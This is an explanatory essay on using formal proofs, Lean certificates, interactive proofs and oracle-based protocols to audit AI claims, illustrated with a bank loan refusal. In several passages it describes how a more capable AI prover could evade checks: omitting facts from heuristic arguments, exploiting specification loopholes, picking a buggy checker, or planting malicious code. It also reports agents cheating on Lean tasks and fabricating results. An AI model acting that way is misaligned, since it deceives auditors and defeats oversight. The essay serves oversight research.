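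Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of this approach on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, and the shortest guaranteed much lower performance than the models achieved. For a given length, a more accurate account of what the model was doing gave a better bound, so the quality of a proof can be used to test how well someone understands the network.

In later work, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied small networks that had learned to combine symmetries according to the rules of group theory. They used their explanation of how these networks worked to construct proofs that ran faster than trying every input. The proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the trained networks.

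The main obstacle is noise, the part of a weight matrix that still looks random after researchers have explained the useful part. Suppose this noise contributes 1,000 terms to the output, each equal to +1 or −1. If the signs are independent, the terms mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 32 in size. But a proof that doesn't examine every sign has to allow for a total of 1,000. These allowances add up across the network, and in a large model they could soon make the bound useless.

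Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed heuristic arguments as a substitute for proof in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic argument treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think they are related. For a sum of 1,000 terms that are each 1 or -1, the estimate for the typical size of the total would be 32. If someone then showed that 500 of the terms always have the same sign as each other, the estimate would rise to about 500. The three researchers wanted a general procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns the best estimate those arguments support, but they did not find one with all the properties they wanted.

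Heuristic estimates could be most useful for failures that are too rare to appear in a test. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models produce particular outputs whose true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. One method, similar in spirit to a heuristic argument, fitted a simple distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated from it. It did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for the search, did better still.

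A heuristic argument also lacks soundness for an auditor facing a more capable prover. The bank's AI system could argue that the 1,000 terms cancel and leave out that 500 of them share a sign. Every statement it made would be true, and the auditor would have to discover the omitted fact without the system's help.

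## Who checks that the formal statement says what was meant?

A prover can't mislead a verifier by leaving a fact out of a formal proof, because each step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the conclusion depends on 1,000 terms being independent, the prover has to prove that they are, which it can't do if 500 of them share a sign. But the proof establishes only the specification, one exact statement, and somebody still has to decide whether that statement matches what people meant.

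Checking that a formal statement says what was meant is easiest in mathematics, because mathematicians mostly agree on what their terms mean. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous results, but the proofs were too long for anyone to read. Experts vouched for one of them within a day because computers had checked it.

### How a small program checks a very long proof

The checking took place in Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. Mathematicians now write proofs in it too, and they maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

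In Lean, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", the prover writes a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that this function returns the right kind of pair, regardless of what A and B are about.

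A long proof consists of very many steps like this one. The kernel checks them all by the same few rules, so a longer proof takes more time to check but doesn't require a more capable kernel. How the prover found the proof doesn't matter. Unlike a PCP verifier, the kernel reads the whole proof and uses no randomness. If its rules are consistent and its code is correct, it never accepts a false statement, however capable the prover is.

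People still have to check the definitions, the statement of the theorem, the axioms and the checker itself. Definitions can go wrong in ways a newcomer wouldn't expect. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose a bank proves that a borrower's income minus her spending is never below zero. If the statement uses natural numbers, it is true of everybody, including someone who spends twice what she earns.

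Axioms are easier to check. A prover could add the conjecture as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, or fill a gap with the keyword "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. But Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one behind "sorry". Most of Mathlib needs only three standard axioms, so any others on the list are easy to spot.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

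Faulty claims are common enough on the Lean community's chat forum that users have standard replies, such as that somebody has changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof, with no "sorry", that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Five minutes later, another user quoted a comment in the code that labelled the zeta function a stub. The Riemann Hypothesis is about the zeta function, so a proof about a stub has no bearing on it. Someone else who claimed to have formalised the hypothesis conceded that their first version had mishandled the domains of its functions.

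A formal statement can differ from what was meant even when everyone involved is careful and honest. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a Lean proof for problem 124 on a well-known list of Paul Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the list, then pointed out that the problem as worded there was easier than the version in a 1996 paper, and that the proof left the harder version open.

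One defence is to fix the statement before anyone sees a proof. A trusted person writes a short challenge file that contains only the theorem, using definitions from Mathlib. A program called Comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes that same theorem and uses only permitted axioms. The auditor has to read one page instead of millions of lines. noze's review *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found the axioms in order, but pointed out that a person still has to read each Lean statement and judge whether it is the conjecture named in the title. If the statement is wrong, the software gives no warning, because the proof is a correct proof of a different theorem.

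### Errors in the checker

Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes. The usual protection is to run several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

Lean's Kernel Arena tests 36 such checkers. In a round from late 2026, the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite. Nine of the others accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. A prover that could choose its checker could therefore have used one of those nine to get an invalid proof accepted. The suite contains only known kinds of invalid proof, so a perfect score doesn't rule out other bugs.

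Proving that a checker is correct would be better. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel written in Lean itself, partly to make it possible to verify the kernel formally. Someone must still read the statement being proved, and the proof has to assume that Lean's logic is consistent, because Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

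A hostile prover could also attack the computer that does the checking, because a Lean file can run code while Lean processes it. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in the files can spoil the verification or destroy data. The auditor can avoid this by exporting the finished proof as plain data, preferably on an isolated machine, and giving only that data to a separate checker.

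### The AI proofs of 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. These equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite at some point. OpenAI released a written proof that it can, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), along with a version in Lean. About 10,000 agents at a time had worked on the problem for 88 hours. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

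Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that the proof concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, accepts a proof of any of the four statements in its official description. The two that assert a breakdown allow the solver to choose a smooth outside force. So the result can answer the question Clay posed and still leave open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Lean can't determine which question people cared about. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed that the published text was narrower than the announcement.

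Lean accepted the proof, but mathematicians still had a 166-page paper to study. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced related results that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had found, according to Quanta Magazine. They published three of the results with Lean proofs, and Buckmaster held back a fourth because its Lean check hadn't finished, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

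The hundreds of manuscripts OpenAI published in early October were hard to read, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Even if a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, a mathematician must check that the formal statement matches the written one, which takes a lot of reading across several hundred papers. There doesn't seem to be a public report on how many of the papers have been checked.

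On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula whose clauses each contain at most three variables has a satisfying assignment. It states that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables within 2^(δn) steps. Refuting it requires showing that for every δ > 0, however small, some algorithm can solve every such problem within that many steps.

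The Lean proof gives a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. That bound is still strong enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. For example, a running time of 2 to the power n/log n would refute it, and so would the slower 2 to the power n/log log n. But Lean has not verified the paper's exact bound, so it would be a mistake to rely on that bound because "Lean had verified it".

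A statement about running time also needs definitions of "algorithm" and "step", and a bad definition could make the theorem worthless. In 1974 Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon studied an idealised machine that can multiply numbers of any length, and combine them bit by bit, in a single step. They showed that it can solve every PSPACE problem in polynomial time. With that definition of a step, the ETH would be false for reasons that have nothing to do with real computers. There is no sign that either company made this mistake, but a reviewer has to check for it.

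Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it. The reviewers have not published a verdict. OpenAI had asked three outside experts to make its proof easier to read, which took them ten days, but according to Geekweek, no person had gone through all of the material when the companies announced the result. Impagliazzo said in an interview in The Standard (2026) that he would much rather a human had made the discovery and could explain the thinking behind it. If the result holds up, it may eventually affect cryptography, though it doesn't break any scheme in use.

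### A certificate for the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a certain line. It has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no ordinary paper. He admitted that he didn't understand all of the mathematics.

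The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because other people had already written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work on Mathlib that includes it. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 needs an explanation because an exception could hide a counterexample. The true zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere. Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.98 there, which isn't zero, so the exception doesn't exclude any zeros.

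The day after the release, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they had run several checkers on an inert export of the proof. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

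HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes a separate set of checks by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland. He compiled every file and found that the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The checker con-leche accepted the proof in about 3 minutes 15 seconds, and another, nanoda, took almost 28 minutes. Five files hit a computation limit in a third checker and passed once he raised it. Sutherland also tried to derive statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is a good way to test a specification because a subtly wrong statement would probably not have the right consequences.

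Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Another team has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026). That is less than half a percent of the original length.

The joint certificate covers only the classical Riemann Hypothesis, though headlines often credit Alpöge with the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also covered a generalized version for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians sometimes use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about many more functions.

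The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize. Its rules, which its president has pointed out predate AI, require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Fields medallist James Maynard said no human fully understands the proof yet. Even so, there is very little reason to doubt that the theorem is true. Its statement fits on one line, people with no stake in the proof wrote that statement beforehand, and several independent programs give the same result. Few claims about decisions have any of these advantages.

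### Several exact meanings of "fair"

The bank's fourth claim was that the refusal was fair. There are several exact definitions of "fair", and the obvious candidates conflict with one another. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people apply for loans. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 600 would. The bank's model makes these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
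| Approved, would default | 80 | 60 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 60% |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| Repayment rate among approved applicants | 90% | 90% |
| Approval rate among people who would default | 40% | 15% |

The bank can prove that it treats good borrowers equally and that an approval means the same thing in both groups. A critic can also prove, just as exactly, that members of group A get loans more often, and that those who would default are almost three times as likely to get one as would-be defaulters in the other group.

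Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if two groups repay at different rates and the model makes mistakes, the last three rows of the table can't all be equal across the groups. A better formula can't fix this, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept. If the bank chooses after seeing its model's results, it can pick whichever definition the model happens to satisfy.

These are also claims about groups, while the applicant asked about her own refusal. Under another definition, similar people should get similar decisions, but someone has to define "similar". Loan officers disagree about whether a self-employed applicant with a high, irregular income is similar to an employee with a lower, steady one, and a proof can't settle that disagreement.

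### Meeting the letter of a specification

In practice, an auditor replaces a vague word with a proxy that a computer can check. For example, the auditor might check that no result depends on religion as a proxy for checking that a bank's model doesn't discriminate against religious groups. The bank could satisfy this proxy exactly with a model that never receives anyone's religion but relies heavily on postcodes. If most people in one district share a religion, the model can still treat them worse than everyone else.

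The phrase "in the client's interest" is also hard to state formally. A regulator might require an AI adviser to recommend the fund with the lowest annual fee among those that match the client's tolerance for risk. The adviser could follow this rule and still recommend a fund that charges clients 5% to withdraw their money. The regulator can add exit charges to the rule, but it can only fix gaps that somebody has noticed.

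A more capable prover is more likely to find the remaining gaps between a specification and its intent. Suppose that one in a billion of the options that satisfy the specification violates its intent while scoring better on whatever the AI system is optimising. A system that examines 1,000 options at random has a one in a million chance of finding such an option, while one that examines ten billion will almost certainly find one and choose it. A system that searches intelligently would need far fewer attempts. The system needn't intend any harm, because it is choosing the option that scores best on the measure it was given. The auditor can therefore be sure that the specification holds in every case and still get a worse result from the more capable system.

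DeepMind had 100 AI agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, and 14% cheated after the researchers had told them not to, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*. Mathematicians can catch such cheating by comparing the proof with a fixed statement, but a regulator has no comparable statement of what "harmless" means.

### Proofs about the physical world

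Some researchers nevertheless want formal guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that such guarantees are possible because a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. People could therefore ask a powerful AI to write both a program and a proof that the program meets a safety specification, then check the proof with simple software that they trust. Hardware could block any program that lacks a valid proof. Even a superintelligent system can't prove a false statement, so the checker wouldn't have to be as capable as the AI.

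David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed this into a general framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a chance of violation below one in a million per year.

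An automatic insulin pump is a simplified example. Suppose the world model assumes that one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose by at most 60 mg/dL, and the specification is that glucose must not fall below 70. At a reading of 190, the pump may give at most 2 units, because 190 − 2 × 60 = 70. A verifier can easily prove that a pump following this rule never violates the specification.

The patient could still die. If her sensor reads 20 too high, her real glucose is 170 and falls to 50. If exercise has made her more sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers her glucose by 90, it falls from 190 to 10. The proof is valid in both cases, but the model it relies on doesn't match the patient.

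Andrew Dickson raised objections of this kind in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof establishes facts about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as the model does. Engineers have good models of computer chips, but nobody has a complete model of a human body, let alone a society. Even with a perfect model, a prediction requires the initial conditions, and nobody can measure the state of every cell in a patient or every belief in a crowd. Dickson also doubted that more advanced AI would soon remove these obstacles. For many of the harms people fear most, such as manipulation, nobody can write the specification.

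Supporters reply that a model can be cautious without being complete. The pump's designers could allow for a sensor error of 20 and a fall of 90 per unit. At a reading of 190, the largest dose is then (190 − 20 − 70)/90, or about 1.1 units. This covers both dangerous cases, but most patients get only a little over half the insulin they could safely have. A model of a whole economy would need such wide margins that it might permit almost no action.

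The system could also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe mode when they diverge. This works well if such a mode exists and the system can reach it in time. An insulin pump can't remove insulin it has already injected, so it has to stop before it gives too much.

Proofs have been useful in engineering even when their models were incomplete. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues (2015) studied ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions, and proved which advice is safe under precise assumptions about how aircraft move and pilots respond. When they compared their theorem with a version of the real system, they found cases where the two conflicted. The comparison exposed advice that engineers needed to examine, though it didn't prove that real flights were safe.

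Dickson's objections are weakest where the specification is narrow and the system is mostly digital. A proof that a program never sends data outside a company's network needs to model little besides the network. His objections are much harder to answer for a claim that an AI system's advice won't harm anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help write the models and specifications, and anything large would require that help. People would then have to audit a long description of the world written by a system that knows more about the world than they do.

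### A language model writes the specification

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small scale in *FORMALJUDGE*. Their system judges whether an AI agent has followed its instructions. A language model breaks the instructions into simple questions, which the system answers from the agent's log, either directly or by having the model interpret it. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, a language for verified programs, and an automatic solver, Z3, checks whether the answers satisfy them.

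In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The solver finds that the cost is within budget but the hotel starts a day too early, so it rejects the booking.

The formal rule in this example requires the hotel to start on *or after* the day of arrival. The solver would correctly prove that a hotel booking from 18 March satisfies this rule, but the traveller would have nowhere to sleep for the first two nights. If such an error can go unnoticed in a one-line rule that researchers chose for a diagram, errors are likely in specifications that a model writes automatically for thousands of tasks.

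The system did better than the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues tested it on the logs of seven agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model, and compared it with asking the same model directly for a verdict. On average, the system was more accurate by about 16 percentage points in tests of unsafe behaviour, 9 in tests of complicated bookings and orders, and 28 in tests where agents fabricated results. Its accuracy was 90% to 97% on the fabrication tests but only 64% to 82% on the bookings and orders.

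In tests of small models as judges of larger agents, the accuracy of ordinary judges fell from 78–85% for agents with 7 billion parameters to 62–71% for agents with 72 billion. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed above 90%, even when it used a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the largest agent. In another experiment, agents received the formal specification and their violations of it, then tried again. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds.

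"Accurate" here means agreement with a panel of three leading AI models, each of which judged every log three times. If the panel missed a deception, a method that also missed it would score as correct. The panel may judge weaker agents well, but an auditor would most need help with agents at least as capable as the panel.

The solver probably contributes less than the paper claims. Once the system has the facts, the solver only evaluates expressions such as 750 ≤ 800, and a correct Python script would give the same answers. A version where the judge wrote Python checks scored much lower, so most of the gain may come from asking simple questions one at a time. This is still valuable because a small model can often answer a simple question correctly when it would get the overall verdict wrong.

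Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes breaks up the instructions badly or misreads the log. They argue that the solver can't be persuaded because it uses only facts from actions and observations, not the agent's explanations. But a language model supplies many of those facts, and an agent that creates a convincing fake file may get the model to supply a false one. The agents in these tests also weren't trying to defeat this checker. Zhou and colleagues warn that someone could design an agent that satisfies the specification while pursuing a hidden objective.

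For the refused loan, a system like this could check that the bank used the applicant's current income and sent her a reason for its decision. It could also include a check on whether the reason was good. The language model would output yes or no for that check, and the solver would treat the output as a fact.

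## Why do these proof systems fail when correctness depends on human judgement?

When nobody can write a formula for part of a computation, complexity theorists let the computation get the answer from a source called an oracle, much as FormalJudge's solver relies on a language model. Everyone in the protocol can query the oracle, but nobody can see how it produces its answers.

Suppose the bank and the regulator agree that the refusal was fair if the bank approved nobody who was a worse risk than the applicant. There is no formula for "a worse risk", but an experienced loan officer can compare two files. The bank approved 10,000 people this year, so the claim becomes a computation that uses 10,000 answers from the officer. For each approved person, the officer compares their file with the applicant's and answers whether they were at least as good a risk. The computation outputs "fair" only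 if every answer is yes, and everything in it except those answers is exact.

An oracle can also stand for a database or an experiment. Chiesa and colleagues give the examples of a physician who judges whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and a laboratory test that measures whether a molecule has the properties its designer claims. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests that the oracle could be a lawyer who judges each passage of a long contract, or the whole web. The checker wants to confirm the result with far fewer questions to the oracle than the computation requires. The loan officer would need almost 1,700 hours to make all 10,000 comparisons at ten minutes each.

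This model simplifies people, mostly in the checker's favour. In it, the officer gives the same answer to the same question every time. His answers are also correct by definition, so if he underrates self-employed people, even a perfect protocol will confirm verdicts that underrate them. And the prover can consult the oracle, which means the AI system can find out or predict what the officer would say. Even with these simplifications, the proof systems that work for ordinary computations fail.

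### Results that hold for every oracle

A result relativises if it stays true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. For example, every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a machine can try all possible certificates one at a time, reusing the same memory. If checking a certificate involves asking the loan officer a question, the machine can ask him too. The argument still works because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the checker.

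Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay introduced this way of thinking in 1975, when they found one oracle with which P equals NP and another with which the two classes differ. This means that no argument that relativises can settle whether P equals NP. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues describe such conflicting oracles as a central theme of the field for almost two decades. Many researchers took such a conflict as a sign that a problem was beyond current methods.

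Interactive proofs were an exception. In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?* (1988), Sipser and Fortnow constructed an oracle with which some problems in co-NP have no interactive proof. (Co-NP contains the problems whose no-answers have short certificates, such as deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment.) Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that they then conjectured the same was true without an oracle. In 1989, he and three colleagues disproved the conjecture with the sum-check protocol.

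Both results are correct. The sum-check protocol must therefore use some property of ordinary formulas that an oracle doesn't have.

### No applicant corresponds to (5, 7)

If the formula includes a question to the loan officer, the last step of sum-check requires his "answer" at a random point such as (5, 7).

Suppose he considers two yes-or-no facts about an applicant: whether she is self-employed (x₁) and whether her income varies (x₂). He would lend in every case except when both are true. His four answers match the polynomial 1 − x₁x₂, which at (5, 7) equals −34, or 67 modulo 101. No applicant corresponds to (5, 7), so he can't arrive at 67 by judging a case. Somebody has to calculate it from all four of his answers:

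24·f(0,0) − 28·f(0,1) − 30·f(1,0) + 35·f(1,1)

If he would also refuse employees with varying incomes, f(0,1) would be 0 instead of 1 and the value would be 95. The value depends on every answer he would give, which is about a trillion answers for an application form with 40 entries. The prover can state a value, but the verifier has nothing to check it against.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that Sipser and Fortnow's oracle was not an unusual case. If someone picks an oracle at random, then with probability 1 the problems with interactive proofs no longer include everything in PSPACE.

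The proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the questions of length n. A machine with little memory can solve it by asking every question in turn and keeping track of one bit, which records whether the number of yes answers so far is odd. Suppose n = 40, which gives about a trillion questions, and the verifier has time to ask 1,000 of them. Changing the oracle's answer to one question changes the correct verdict, but the verifier has only about a one in a billion chance of asking that question if it is a typical one. A prover that convinced the verifier before the change can therefore send the same messages afterwards and convince it again, although the claim is now false.

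Chang and colleagues also found a weaker kind of proof that works with every oracle. Suppose the prover claims that a computation gets from its starting state to a certain final state in a million steps. The verifier asks for the state at the halfway point, picks one half at random, and repeats this until a single step is left, which it checks, asking the oracle if necessary. If a claim is false, at least one of its halves must be false. This method covers all of PSPACE if we require only that the verifier accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, with no minimum gap between the two. But it has the same flaw as the naive way to check a circuit layer by layer: after 20 halvings, the chance of catching a false claim may be only about one in a million. Polynomials can raise that chance to near certainty, but the oracle prevents the verifier from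 using them.

Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) can also fail when a claim depends on an oracle. Fortnow considers the claim that the oracle answers yes to some question of a given length. The question itself is an ordinary certificate for this claim, because a checker can read it and then ask the oracle. But if the question is a million bits long and a PCP verifier reads only 1,000 bits of the proof, it usually can't recover the whole question to ask it. Fortnow used this to construct an oracle with which the PCP theorem is false. Kilian's protocol and universal arguments both start from a PCP, so they don't automatically carry over to human judgement either.

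### One false answer in 10,000

Suppose all these difficulties were solved. The prover writes down what it claims are the officer's 10,000 answers, commits to the list with a hash tree, and gives a valid proof that "fair" follows from it. The officer would have said no about one approved applicant, the branch manager's cousin, but the prover writes "yes" for that comparison and records the other 9,999 answers correctly.

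If the auditor has the officer repeat 100 comparisons chosen at random, she has a 1% chance of including the false one. For a 95% chance, the officer would have to repeat 9,500.

The redundant encoding of a PCP can't help here, because the prover can encode the false list just as properly as the true one. In Katz's construction the two encodings would differ in half of their entries, but the auditor sees only one of them. To find a difference, she needs an entry of the true encoding. A typical entry is the sum of the officer's answers to about 5,000 of the comparisons, and he would have to make all of them to supply it. By contrast, Katz's verifier could combine equations with little computation because it already had the value each equation required.

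*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves this limit in the random oracle model (ROM). No succinct argument, meaning one with short messages and a fast verifier, like Kilian's, can cover all computations that consult a random oracle. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange many messages and the protocol only has to stop provers with limited computing power, so using cryptography doesn't remove the limit.

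Chiesa and colleagues explain the computation behind the theorem with a simplified version of drug discovery. A table of random bits has m columns and 2ᵐ rows. Each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and 0 means that the molecule passed. A molecule is valid if it passes every test, and the prover claims that a valid molecule exists. Anyone who knows which row to look at can check it with m questions. For anyone who doesn't, finding a valid row is hopeless when m is large, because each row has only a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of being valid. About 37% of such tables have no valid row at all.

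Now suppose the table has no valid row. A cheating prover picks a row at random and sends the messages an honest prover would send if all the entries in that row were 0. The verifier can detect this only by asking the oracle about that row, so it has to learn which row the prover picked.

The row's label is m random bits, and the prover needs to send roughly that many to identify it. If m is a billion, the prover must send about 125 megabytes, whereas Kilian's protocol would send a few megabytes for an ordinary computation of that size. If the messages are too short to identify the row, the protocol must either accept some false claims or reject some true ones.

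A prover with unlimited computing power could do even more damage. With 10,000 tests, one would expect about 10,000 rows in the table to fail exactly one test. The prover could find one of these rows and claim that it passes every test. The verifier would then have to run nearly all the tests to be reasonably sure of catching the lie.

By the same argument, the prover can't keep the molecule secret if the verifier has to ask about the row. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this holds in general, even if the verifier does more work than the original computation. An auditor may therefore have to see confidential information to be convinced of a judgement about medical records or loan files.

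The theorem covers protocols that must work for all computations with a random oracle, and human judgement isn't random. As Chiesa and colleagues point out, their bound assumes that the test results are independent. But similar molecules often behave similarly, and an officer who considers an applicant a good risk would almost certainly say the same if the applicant's income were ten dollars higher. A checker could use such regularities to ask fewer questions, but someone would first have to state them precisely. They would also have to hold for the cases that a dishonest prover chooses, which may be unusual.

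Otherwise, the protocol needs an extra assumption. Researchers have tried assuming that the prover faces an honest opponent, that a few wrong answers can't change the verdict, or that the oracle signs its answers.

### The relativisation heuristic

Based on these results, Irving and Marshall of AISI propose as a rule of thumb that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Their reason is that the verifier in AI oversight is ultimately a person. We can ask people questions, but we don't have a person's judgement as a circuit, and we can't extend it to points like (5, 7). Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, which is another reason to want guarantees that hold with any oracle.

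The rule changes how many provers a checker needs, and what they must be able to do. Irving and Marshall compare three classes of problems:

| Problems to check | If the proof need not relativise | If it must relativise |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate | Two competing provers, with each able to question the other repeatedly without it remembering earlier questions |
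| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers with pointers into a stored table of unlimited size |

RE contains the problems whose yes-answers a program can confirm in finite time, however long, such as whether a given program ever stops. No computer has unlimited storage, so the last row is mostly of theoretical interest, and Irving and Marshall themselves call it silly.

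The guarantee in the middle column holds even if all the provers are dishonest, but the one in the right-hand column requires them to compete and depends on one of them arguing for the truth as well as it can. So an auditor who wants to include human judgement has to make a new assumption about the AI systems she is checking, even for PSPACE.

Results about oracles apply more directly to AI oversight than to ordinary computations, because an oversight protocol really does consult human judgement, whose workings nobody can inspect. For ordinary computations, the oracle is only a thought experiment, and using it to predict what is true has misled people before. Sipser and Fortnow's conjecture was wrong, and Fortnow later argued against drawing any such conclusions from random oracles.

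Irving and Marshall haven't defined exactly what counts as a result that doesn't relativise, and they think somebody may find a useful application that breaks their rule. They would welcome one, because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule doesn't apply where a better verifier than a person is available. For example, a model that proves its answers about greatest common divisors can use any proof system, because a short program checks the result. The bank's claim about the score is another such case.

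Relativising isn't enough to make a protocol useful, either. A single oracle that all the parties share represents what people can and can't judge, but not what the AI systems can't work out. For example, an honest system might be unable to find the flaw in another system's argument.

### Oracles that can answer at (5, 7)

Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, study a case between ordinary formulas and black boxes. The claim still refers only to the oracle's answers on inputs of 0s and 1s, but the verifier can also ask for the value, at any point, of a low-degree polynomial that matches those answers. They say a result algebrises if it holds under these conditions for every oracle and every such polynomial, and they show that IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP both do. The sum-check protocol changes only at the last step, where the verifier asks for the polynomial's value at the point it needs,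 such as (5, 7).

This extra access can let a checker count approvals with a single question. Suppose the officer's answers match 1 − x₁x₂. Modulo 101, one half is 51, since 2 × 51 = 102 = 1. At (51, 51) the polynomial equals 26, and multiplying by 4, the number of possible applicants, gives 104, which is 3 modulo 101. That is the number of cases in which he would lend. For a form with 40 entries and a large enough field, one such question would count his approvals among a trillion possible applicants. It would also solve the odd-or-even problem that Chang and colleagues used to defeat interactive proofs.

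But somebody has to calculate those values, and the verifier has to trust them. For a database such as a fixed loan file, the auditor or an organisation she trusts can calculate them in one pass. Chen and colleagues have a protocol for oracles of this type in which the verifier queries the oracle only once, however many queries the computation makes. Like Kilian's protocol, it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

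Calculating the polynomial would require a trillion judgements from a loan officer. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. The bank might, for example, train a model to imitate the officer. If the auditor has the model's weights, she no longer needs an oracle, because the model is an ordinary computation whose output GKR can check. But the proof would establish only that the model classifies the refusal as fair. She would still have to ask the officer whether he agrees, and a prover that has detailed information about the model could search for cases where he doesn't.

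## Does a second, equally capable AI close the gap?

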